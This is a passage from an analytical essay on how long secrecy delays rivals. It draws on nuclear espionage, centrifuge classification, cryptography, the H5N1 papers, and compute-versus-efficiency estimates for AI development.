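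Even if uranium and reactors set the date, espionage could have saved as much as two years, because much of what the spies sent was about the plants. Soviet engineers learned from reports on reactors and uranium separation which processes the Americans had made to work and which problems to expect. Such information shortens construction, because engineers avoid designing a plant around a process that fails. Fermi's result on carbon was also relevant to building reactors. Soviet physicists had once neglected carbon, but they used graphite in their first reactor in 1946.

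The stolen design may also have eased the shortage of uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that the simplest kind of bomb needs separated uranium, which the Soviet Union would have struggled to produce from its poor ore. The ore was good enough to make plutonium, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. On this account, Western efforts to corner the world's uranium might have worked far better if the design had stayed secret, because the design let the Soviet Union manage with worse ore.

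According to the essay, if developers can build much more powerful AI systems just by scaling up current ones, stolen ideas about algorithms will matter little, and no single secret will be as valuable as the plutonium design. Spies could still pass on a great deal about engineering, such as how to process data or assemble the necessary computing power.

### What people expected in 1945

Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build an atomic bomb. He relied heavily on control of uranium ore and thought little of Soviet industry. Walter Carpenter, president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium plant, told a government committee in June 1945 that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant, even with the basic plans. That month, a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck guessed that other countries might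 overcome the American head start in three or four years.

The Soviet Union started its large reactor just under three years after Hiroshima and carried out its first test after four. The Chicago scientists were nearly right, Carpenter was somewhat too pessimistic about the plant, and Groves was wrong by about sixteen years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, wrote in September 1944 that a capable country could reach the point where the United States then stood in three or four years. The first large American plutonium reactor started that month, and the Soviet one started three years and nine months later.

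Groves was right that uranium was the bottleneck, but he assumed it would stay one. The Soviet government put huge numbers of people, many of them prisoners, to work mining poor deposits in Central Asia and eastern Europe. American intelligence officers repeated the mistake. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, they gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, partly because they underestimated the Soviet supply of ore. Someone who argues that a follower is too short of materials to benefit from a method should ask how much money and labor its government would commit to ending the shortage.

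### Copying a bomb with and without experience

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi thought that followers also lacked know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they use the history of the bomb and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that the designers relied on judgement that no document contains. They argue that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, later scientists would have to partly reinvent them. As historical evidence, their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, notes that the documents from Fuchs did not solve every Soviet problem, and that both the Soviet Union and Britain took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it.

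That is surprising if a method is mostly information, since copying should then be quicker than inventing. It could mean that a method also depends on experience, or it could be explained by a shortage of industrial plant. Britain is the better case for telling these explanations apart. About two dozen scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, including the man who later led the British design. They brought home the kind of experience that Collins's laser builders could get only from people with a working laser. The United States cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, nearly six years later. Its first reactor for making plutonium started only in October 1950, and the plutonium for the test was ready weeks beforehand.

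A country with plenty of know-how and much of the method thus took longer than the Soviet Union, which had hardly any experienced people but had stolen papers and spent far more. MacKenzie and Spinardi give good evidence that documents were not enough, but weaker evidence that missing know-how explains the long delays, because both countries were waiting for plutonium.

An American experiment in the 1960s came closer to testing design knowledge on its own. In the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources alone. The laboratory judged their design credible. But the physicists only had to persuade experts on paper and didn't have to manufacture anything, which takes a lot of know-how. Design knowledge is one of many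 things a country needs besides the will to build a bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists others, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

### The gas centrifuge

In the 1940s the huge cost of separating uranium kept most countries out of the field. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the two forms of uranium much more cheaply, could have changed this, but Groves dropped it during the war because the machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist held prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped solve the problem there with a simpler machine. The Soviet Union lost its secret after releasing him in 1956, when he told American officials what he had done. He reproduced the work at the University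 of Virginia between 1958 and 1960.

Zippe's results worried the American Atomic Energy Commission because a country could hide a centrifuge plant in a modest building. West Germany and the Netherlands were developing the technology openly. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States persuaded both countries and Britain to classify further work in 1960 and 1961. The commission's chairman, John McCone, suspected that controlling the secret might be impossible but thought it "worth trying". News of the talks leaked to a trade publication, and in October 1960 *The New York Times* put the story on its front page. The attempt to hide the centrifuge made it better known around the world, much as the missing papers had alerted Flerov.

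American officials also asked how much time secrecy would gain. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) summarises 1964 estimates by the contractor Union Carbide.

| Kind of country | Years to a centrifuge plant without knowledge of American work | Years with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 8 | 5 |
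| Intermediate, such as Brazil | About 9 | About 7 |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | Could not build one alone | About 9, with foreign advisers and equipment |

Secrecy would thus have accounted for three of the eight years an industrial country needed and two of the nine an intermediate country needed. Secrecy could explain a smaller share of the delay in countries with less industry, as we would expect if lack of industry was the greater obstacle. These were forecasts, however, and the contractor had raised its estimate for industrial countries from five years to eight since 1960.

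The four governments let few people know the secret. Burr reports that by late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. But in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from a Dutch plant. He still needed a secret network to buy equipment and materials, and his organisation later supplied Iran and North Korea. The secret had leaked to Pakistan within about 15 years. If Union Carbide's estimate of eight years was right, an industrial country would have rediscovered the method sooner.

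Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that most countries didn't need to steal anything to build centrifuges. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and simple resources. In his account of Union Carbide's project, which the National Security Archive cites, a team of no more than 15 people made all the parts and had a group of connected machines running within 15 months. That team could draw on Zippe's results and on American workshops, so the project is better evidence of the size of the job than of how a poor country would manage alone.

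Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary manufacturing improved while the centrifuge stayed the same. A secret about a fixed technology therefore loses value as followers become more capable, although a leader that keeps improving its technology can stay ahead. Most of the countries in Kemp's study stopped short of building weapons, mainly for political reasons, he thinks, so the spread of the centrifuge does not show how many countries wanted a bomb.

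He found one remaining barrier, which is that a state has to know how to run a research and development programme. Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network, but it had still not enriched any uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003.

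## Secrecy in cryptography and bird-flu research, where little industry was needed

A new cipher takes a mathematician and a computer, and an altered virus takes a small, well-equipped laboratory. Neither needs anything like the reactors and mines that delayed the Soviet bomb. So in the earlier arithmetic for a follower that builds while it searches, the building time E is close to zero. The follower is ready almost as soon as it has the method, so nearly every month that secrecy adds to the search delays the result by a month. But the search also takes few resources, because nobody needs a factory to rediscover a mathematical idea. Secrets of this kind should therefore matter a lot while they last, but they may not last long.

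### Public-key encryption, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key, the only one that can decrypt it. The best-known version, RSA, works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

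James Ellis, of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in an internal report of January 1970 that encryption without a shared secret key was possible in principle. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, including him, had thought it impossible and so had no reason to look for it. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report that described protecting phone calls by having the recipient add noise to the line and then subtract it. Once he asked whether ordinary encryption could do something similar, the proof took a few minutes.

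Ellis was weak in number theory and left the practical version to others. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ that year, wrote down what was essentially RSA. In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson described a scheme based on a different hard problem, calculating logarithms in a finite set of numbers. He later simplified it into a way for two strangers to agree on a key.

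Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of this. They published the general idea in June 1976 and a practical way to agree on a key that November. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, had devised RSA by April 1977. GCHQ did not make its account public until December 1997, and Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention, according to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

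Academics found RSA only ten months after the general idea became public. GCHQ had taken nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, probably because so few people with the right mathematics were allowed to know about the problem. GCHQ also made little use of its lead. In a December 1977 document quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis described the technique as only then "being considered for possible applications".

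### An attack that IBM kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and its central computer. The result became the American government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a known way, has them encrypted and compares the results. At certain steps the secret key changes both messages in the same way, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Some patterns of differences then appear more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out the key.

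Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) how the team chose the cipher's internal tables to make these patterns rare. In the best published version of the attack, the victim's own machine must encrypt about 1.6 × 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

IBM and the government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, IBM decided that giving the reasons would reveal the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and the United States would lose an advantage over other countries if it were revealed. Many people suspected that the reasons were withheld to hide a deliberate weakness, but Coppersmith says that the design choices made the cipher stronger.

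Academics worked out the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the attack that year, and in 1989 Shamir showed that he could break a shortened version of DES, but he didn't explain how. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed.

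### Why one secret lasted longer

| Idea | Known in secret | Published by others | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys are possible in principle | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on logarithms | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

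Open cryptography research was a tiny field throughout. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. So few researchers could easily overlook an idea for 16 years, but they found public-key cryptography much faster, so the field's size can't be the whole explanation.

The difference between the two problems probably mattered more. Hellman could see that computers and communications were merging and that businesses would need encryption, so the importance of the problem he and Diffie were working on was clear to outsiders. Nobody outside IBM and the intelligence agencies had a similar reason to look for differential cryptanalysis. The obvious cipher to practise on was DES, which IBM had designed to resist the attack, so a researcher who tried comparing pairs of messages would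 have found little encouragement. Some academics worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, but they didn't discover the attack from them. It began to emerge when den Boer studied a cipher whose designers had not guarded against it.

This explanation rests on very few cases, and we know of them only because somebody rediscovered the secrets and the original owners later admitted to having them. The lags also measure how long academics took to rediscover the secrets, and a foreign intelligence service could have found the same ideas earlier and kept quiet. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, allowed for this possibility in 1979 when he wrote of ideas known "(as we suppose) only to us".

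If the explanation is right, an AI company can't expect to keep a method secret for long when every other developer is working on the same problem. A method that nobody outside the company suspects might stay secret much longer, if the company's products give no hint of it.

### The NSA tries to restrict papers

The NSA noticed at once that academics had discovered public-key cryptography. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* quotes an internal memorandum from October 1976 which concluded that the technique was "a “SECRET” no longer". The agency worried less about this technique than about the new public field of research, which it feared would teach foreign governments to protect their messages better.

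In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's work, that papers on encryption might break arms export laws. Meyer had given only his home address, but *Science* magazine found out that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

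Hellman and two of his students were due to speak at an IEEE symposium that October. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the university's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned that Stanford couldn't pay their fines or go to jail for them. The students stood on the stage while Hellman read their papers, and the government took no action. By then RSA's inventors had offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people had asked for one.

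Secrecy orders on patents were a stronger tool. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, and in 1978 the Patent Office told him he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government withdrew both orders within the year.

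The NSA also reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic research. In 1980 it told the foundation that publishing the results of work proposed by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security, and it offered to discuss funding the work itself. The foundation funded both proposals anyway, but Adleman had to agree to show the foundation any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. The NSA had earlier approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Stanford Magazine, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". To stop a dangerous method, reviewers have to recognise it before its inventors have found it, which is hard even for experts.

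### Voluntary review

Inman tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but it had no chance in Congress. He then turned to the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, but neither authors nor journals had to obey. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared the voluntary system would become compulsory.

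By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, particularly because journals were considering the papers at the same time.

The system restricted very little, and it may have missed authors who submitted nothing because they expected trouble. Gregory Breit's wartime committee on fission had been far more effective, because editors showed it papers before printing them and most physicists shared its aim. In 1981 the United States was at peace, and many cryptographers thought the public needed their work. The review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as the uses of cryptography multiplied. A presidential directive in 1985 left most federally funded fundamental research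 unrestricted unless the government classified it.

### The end of most export controls

The government kept more control over products. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials also used the rules on technical data to restrict the presentation of academic research at open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend.

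In written answers printed in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the NSA said it approved over 90% of the encryption products referred to it for export. This doesn't count products that companies weakened first or never submitted. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values. A 56-bit DES key has 65,536 times as many. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying possible keys on ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

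By then anyone could read about strong methods in a textbook, so the licences couldn't keep foreigners from learning them. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. The government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export most consumer encryption products, with keys of any length, after a technical review. It also let programmers post source code publicly if they notified the government.

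The controls probably slowed the use of strong encryption in ordinary software, but demand was also low. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreigners adopted the academics' ideas far more slowly than he had expected, and that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. Hellman added that people who encrypt their messages often make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys. Even when a method needs no industry, it can therefore take years before people want it and use it properly.

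### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories independently altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The American government had paid for both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

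The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts, to review the papers. On 20 December 2011 it announced that the board had recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

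The advice would have kept the recipe secret, but everyone would still have known that such a virus was possible. Fouchier had also already described his work at a conference in Malta that September. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days while governments discussed it, but the pause lasted a year.

In February, participants at a small World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board considered revised versions and changed its mind. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

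The board gave several reasons. It no longer thought the papers would immediately enable someone to do harm. The revised versions explained the results more clearly, and Fouchier's virus turned out to be less deadly to the animals than some members had understood. The board had also heard new evidence that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in natural viruses. It thought countries would be less willing to share information about influenza if the United States held such results back. Officials had also not found a workable way to send the full papers only to selected people. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been arranged to produce this result.

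### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, whose officials held that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules. He thought the exemption for basic research covered him, but he applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days.

The licence didn't change what he published. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that he had needed one. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence, because Erasmus already had one and no longer had a sufficient interest in the case. China's draft controls on AI leave it similarly unclear whether first papers on restricted methods would need a licence.

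*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included their methods, so the dispute delayed them by some months but removed none of the essential details.

### Would know-how have stopped anyone?

Fouchier argued that terrorists lacked the expertise to make his virus, and that states with the expertise didn't need his paper. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies assess biological weapons, later used the dispute to argue that such assessments pay too much attention to published information and too little to laboratory skill. On this view, the need for skill gave more protection than cutting a few pages from a paper could have.

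There is good evidence that such skill is hard to acquire. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and members with scientific training, but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several national programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that poor management and missing know-how held them back even when they had the materials.

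But Fouchier's argument leaves out people between the amateur and the national laboratory. Many virologists have the general skills and could lack only the particular steps. The FBI concluded that the man who posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001 was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though some experts doubt its case. A redacted paper might have slowed someone like that, though an experienced virologist who knew the result was possible could have worked out some of what was missing. The know-how argument is therefore convincing about untrained groups, but it doesn't show that redaction would have been useless against everyone.

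Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. That is weak evidence for either side, because very few people want to start a pandemic and we can't tell whether the papers would have helped any of them.

### Who gains when a method is published

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a method helps attackers only if they would not have got it anyway and can use it. Publication therefore most helps people who are able to apply a method but not to discover it. They call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", which is unrelated to the bargaining effect of the same name in Stafford and Trager's model. Fouchier was in effect claiming that nobody dangerous fell within Shevlane and Dafoe's zone.

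Defenders gain from publication only under similar conditions, and only if an effective defence exists and people can put it in place at a reasonable cost. The balance therefore differs a good deal between fields.

- A software company can often fix a newly published flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, so publication usually favours defenders, at least if the company gets some warning.
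- In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete defence was to replace the locks.
- A centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb, but it doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

Publishing details of a virus falls somewhere in between. The details can help with surveillance and vaccines, but vaccines take time and don't exist for every virus. The board changed its mind about H5N1 partly because of new evidence about these benefits.

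Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice to request a payment, they relied on people's trust in voices they know, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a laboratory can't use it alone to decide whether to publish.

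They also point out that different parts of a publication help different groups. A new insight matters most to capable groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since experts can write their own from the paper, and trained weights help groups that can't afford to train the model. A follower with good engineers and few chips would therefore gain most from the weights and from insights that reduce the compute it needs.

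### Stopping misuse and delaying a rival

Limiting misuse and delaying a rival state are different aims, although the same restriction may serve both. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, discusses malicious groups and authoritarian governments together under misuse, but they pose different problems. Malicious groups are numerous and mostly weak, but any one of them could do harm. A rival state is a single strong competitor that probably has the know-how and may find the withheld method itself.

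Suppose a small group has a 1% chance of rediscovering a dangerous method in any year. Secrecy would delay that group by 100 years on average. But if 100 such groups work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Secrecy can therefore delay each group for a long time and still fail to prevent misuse.

A six-month delay may be very useful to a company or state that wants to stay ahead, even if its rival eventually gets the method. It does much less to prevent misuse unless someone uses the time to prepare a defence.

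The NSA hid differential cryptanalysis mostly for competitive reasons. Publishing the attack would have helped designers everywhere make stronger ciphers, which Shevlane and Dafoe would count as a benefit to defenders, but those ciphers would have made foreign messages harder for the NSA to read. The board's first advice on H5N1, by contrast, was meant to keep the details from people who might release a virus while still sharing them with foreign health officials.

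## How far better methods make up for scarce computing power

A language model trained with less compute still works, though less well, whereas a bomb without plutonium doesn't work at all. Better methods can therefore make up at least partly for less compute, and vice versa.

Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the method

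Efficiency is measured relative to an older method. If a new architecture reaches the same capability with half the operations, its efficiency is 2, and a training run of 10^25 operations matches one of 2 × 10^25 operations with the old architecture. Epoch AI also counts better training data as a gain in efficiency, and suspects that it explains most of the recent gains. A ban on publishing methods would not directly affect gains from better data.

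### Turning efficiency into months

A follower without the new method can wait until it has enough chips to do without it. If its compute grows by a factor of g each year, a method that raises efficiency by a factor of M is worth

months = 12 × log M ÷ log g

Suppose its compute grows fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months. A method that doubles efficiency is then worth six months.

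*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said leading companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. The formula converts these gains as follows.

| Gain in efficiency | Worth, if compute grows fourfold a year | Worth, if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.6 months | 3.2 months |
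| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 40 months |

Fourfold annual growth is realistic for a leader. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Anthropic's spending on compute as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A follower under export controls may grow more slowly, so it would need longer to make up for lacking the same method. If its supply of chips stops growing, it can't make up for the missing method by waiting.

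The table overstates the delay if the follower's other methods keep improving. Suppose public methods become three times as efficient each year while the computing power of the follower's chips grows fourfold. The follower's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and keeping secret a method that doubles efficiency delays it by only 3.3 months.

Several secret methods together may also be worth less than their separate values suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a set of well-known improvements on small models. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the combination achieved only 7.9-fold. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the combined gain is equivalent to 18 months of growth, rather than the predicted 27.

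### When both sides have the method

Better methods help followers catch up with leaders only if they help the followers more. If the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1, a method that doubles efficiency for both gives them 20 and 2 units of effective compute, and the gap is still tenfold. Epoch AI made this point in its April 2026 essay.

If the leader keeps the method secret, the gap becomes 20 to 1. With fourfold growth a year, the follower needs 20 months to reach the leader's present level with the method and 26 without it. Secrecy accounts for 6 of the 26 months, and the shortage of chips accounts for the other 20.

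Chinese developers have lagged by less than 20 months. The lag is this short partly because public methods keep improving. A follower whose effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows twelvefold a year closes a tenfold gap in about 11 months. Followers also train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models, and leaders don't put all their extra compute into a single training run.

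Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of efficiency improvements that reach everyone. The "access effect" lets more developers afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" gives every developer a better model for the same money. A follower can therefore afford what the leader had before, while the leader uses the same improvement to build something better.

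Their basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, but they add that large developers may also have proprietary methods, which widen the gap. Restricting publication delays the access effect for followers without reducing the performance effect for the leader.

Followers can catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute could add little after that. For most purposes, it is less clear whether such a ceiling exists. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the answer depends on how people value performance. They compare two developers, one whose spending on compute grows exponentially and one whose spending stays fixed, and assume that both benefit from better chips and methods. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the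 percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit, the gap disappears only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute.

A software engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours, and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch of work, will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. An engineer who wants the agent to work alone for as long as it can will keep noticing the difference. By one estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a model that scores 99% could need far more compute than one that scores 98%. A follower that only needs an adequate system can thus tolerate a shortage of chips, and a missing method, much better than one that needs the best system.

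### Compute and company secrets in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much compute and companies' private advantages contributed to real models. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

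log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The log-odds of a score s are ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), with s adjusted for lucky guesses. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The number 0.79 means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. The period term covers improvements shared by the whole field, and the company term covers whatever made one developer's models consistently better than others of the same size and date. The remainder covers what was specific to each model.

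Any of these terms can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. The period term was 0.69 higher for the latest models than for the earliest, and 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) is about 7.5. Shared progress over roughly a year and a half thus had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute. A follower that received none of this progress, and whose compute grew fourfold a year, would have fallen about 17 months further behind.

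Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model from the start of their period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The share they attribute to compute rose from 77% for the first model to 88% for the second. The improvement in log-odds breaks down like this:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
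|---|---|
| More compute (nearly 5,000 times as much) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell fiftyfold, with shared progress and company advantages contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from each operation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies, so a company's secrets evidently don't make all its models efficient. After allowing for company and date, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

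### How far to trust those figures

The 80% to 90% figure depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI hasn't published. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, which looks too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training of its released models. If a chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second, $500 million would buy about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, a fifteenth of the GPT-4.5 estimate. But the conclusion probably still holds. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute and the 0.79 stayed the same, compute would still contribute 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

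A bigger problem is that the company terms are least certain for the companies with the most secrets. The central estimate makes OpenAI about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the standard error is so large that the range runs from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The study is good evidence that companies differ in efficiency, but we can't use it to determine how much OpenAI or Anthropic gains from its secret methods.

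The company terms also include anything else a developer does well, such as choosing data, training on a stronger model's answers or running its clusters well. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the end point of the fiftyfold fall, was cut down from a larger model, and its compute figure excludes the training of that larger model. A published paper would have given a follower only some of these advantages.

Many of the 809 models are also adaptations of the same base models, so they aren't 809 independent tests. The data end in March 2025, before several generations of frontier models, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they didn't know how much compute these use when answering. When they added the ten reasoning models for which they had scores, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, although it still mattered most. On a second test, of competition mathematics,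 compute accounted for a somewhat smaller share of frontier performance, 73% to 75%, and they estimated shared progress at 11-fold.

In the study, a method that every developer adopted counts toward the shared term, whether its inventor published it or rivals found it out. The company term is small at the frontier, but this could mean either that secrets are worth little or that valuable secrets soon spread.

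### Methods that help only at large scale

Followers with few chips may gain less than the leader from the same method. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained small versions of both, with up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's error fell faster as they added compute.

If the avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old design and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a, the factor by which switching reduces the compute needed grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). Epoch AI used the curves in an earlier version of the paper to estimate the transformer's advantage at 6.3 times with 10^15 operations and 26 times with 3 × 10^16. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6.

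Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations. They estimate that efficiency rose about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of data and parameters) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The middle factor comes from a change in how developers spend extra compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of it into larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. Together, the transformer and this rebalancing account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Both help more as compute grows. At the small scale of the experiments, all the tested changes combined reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

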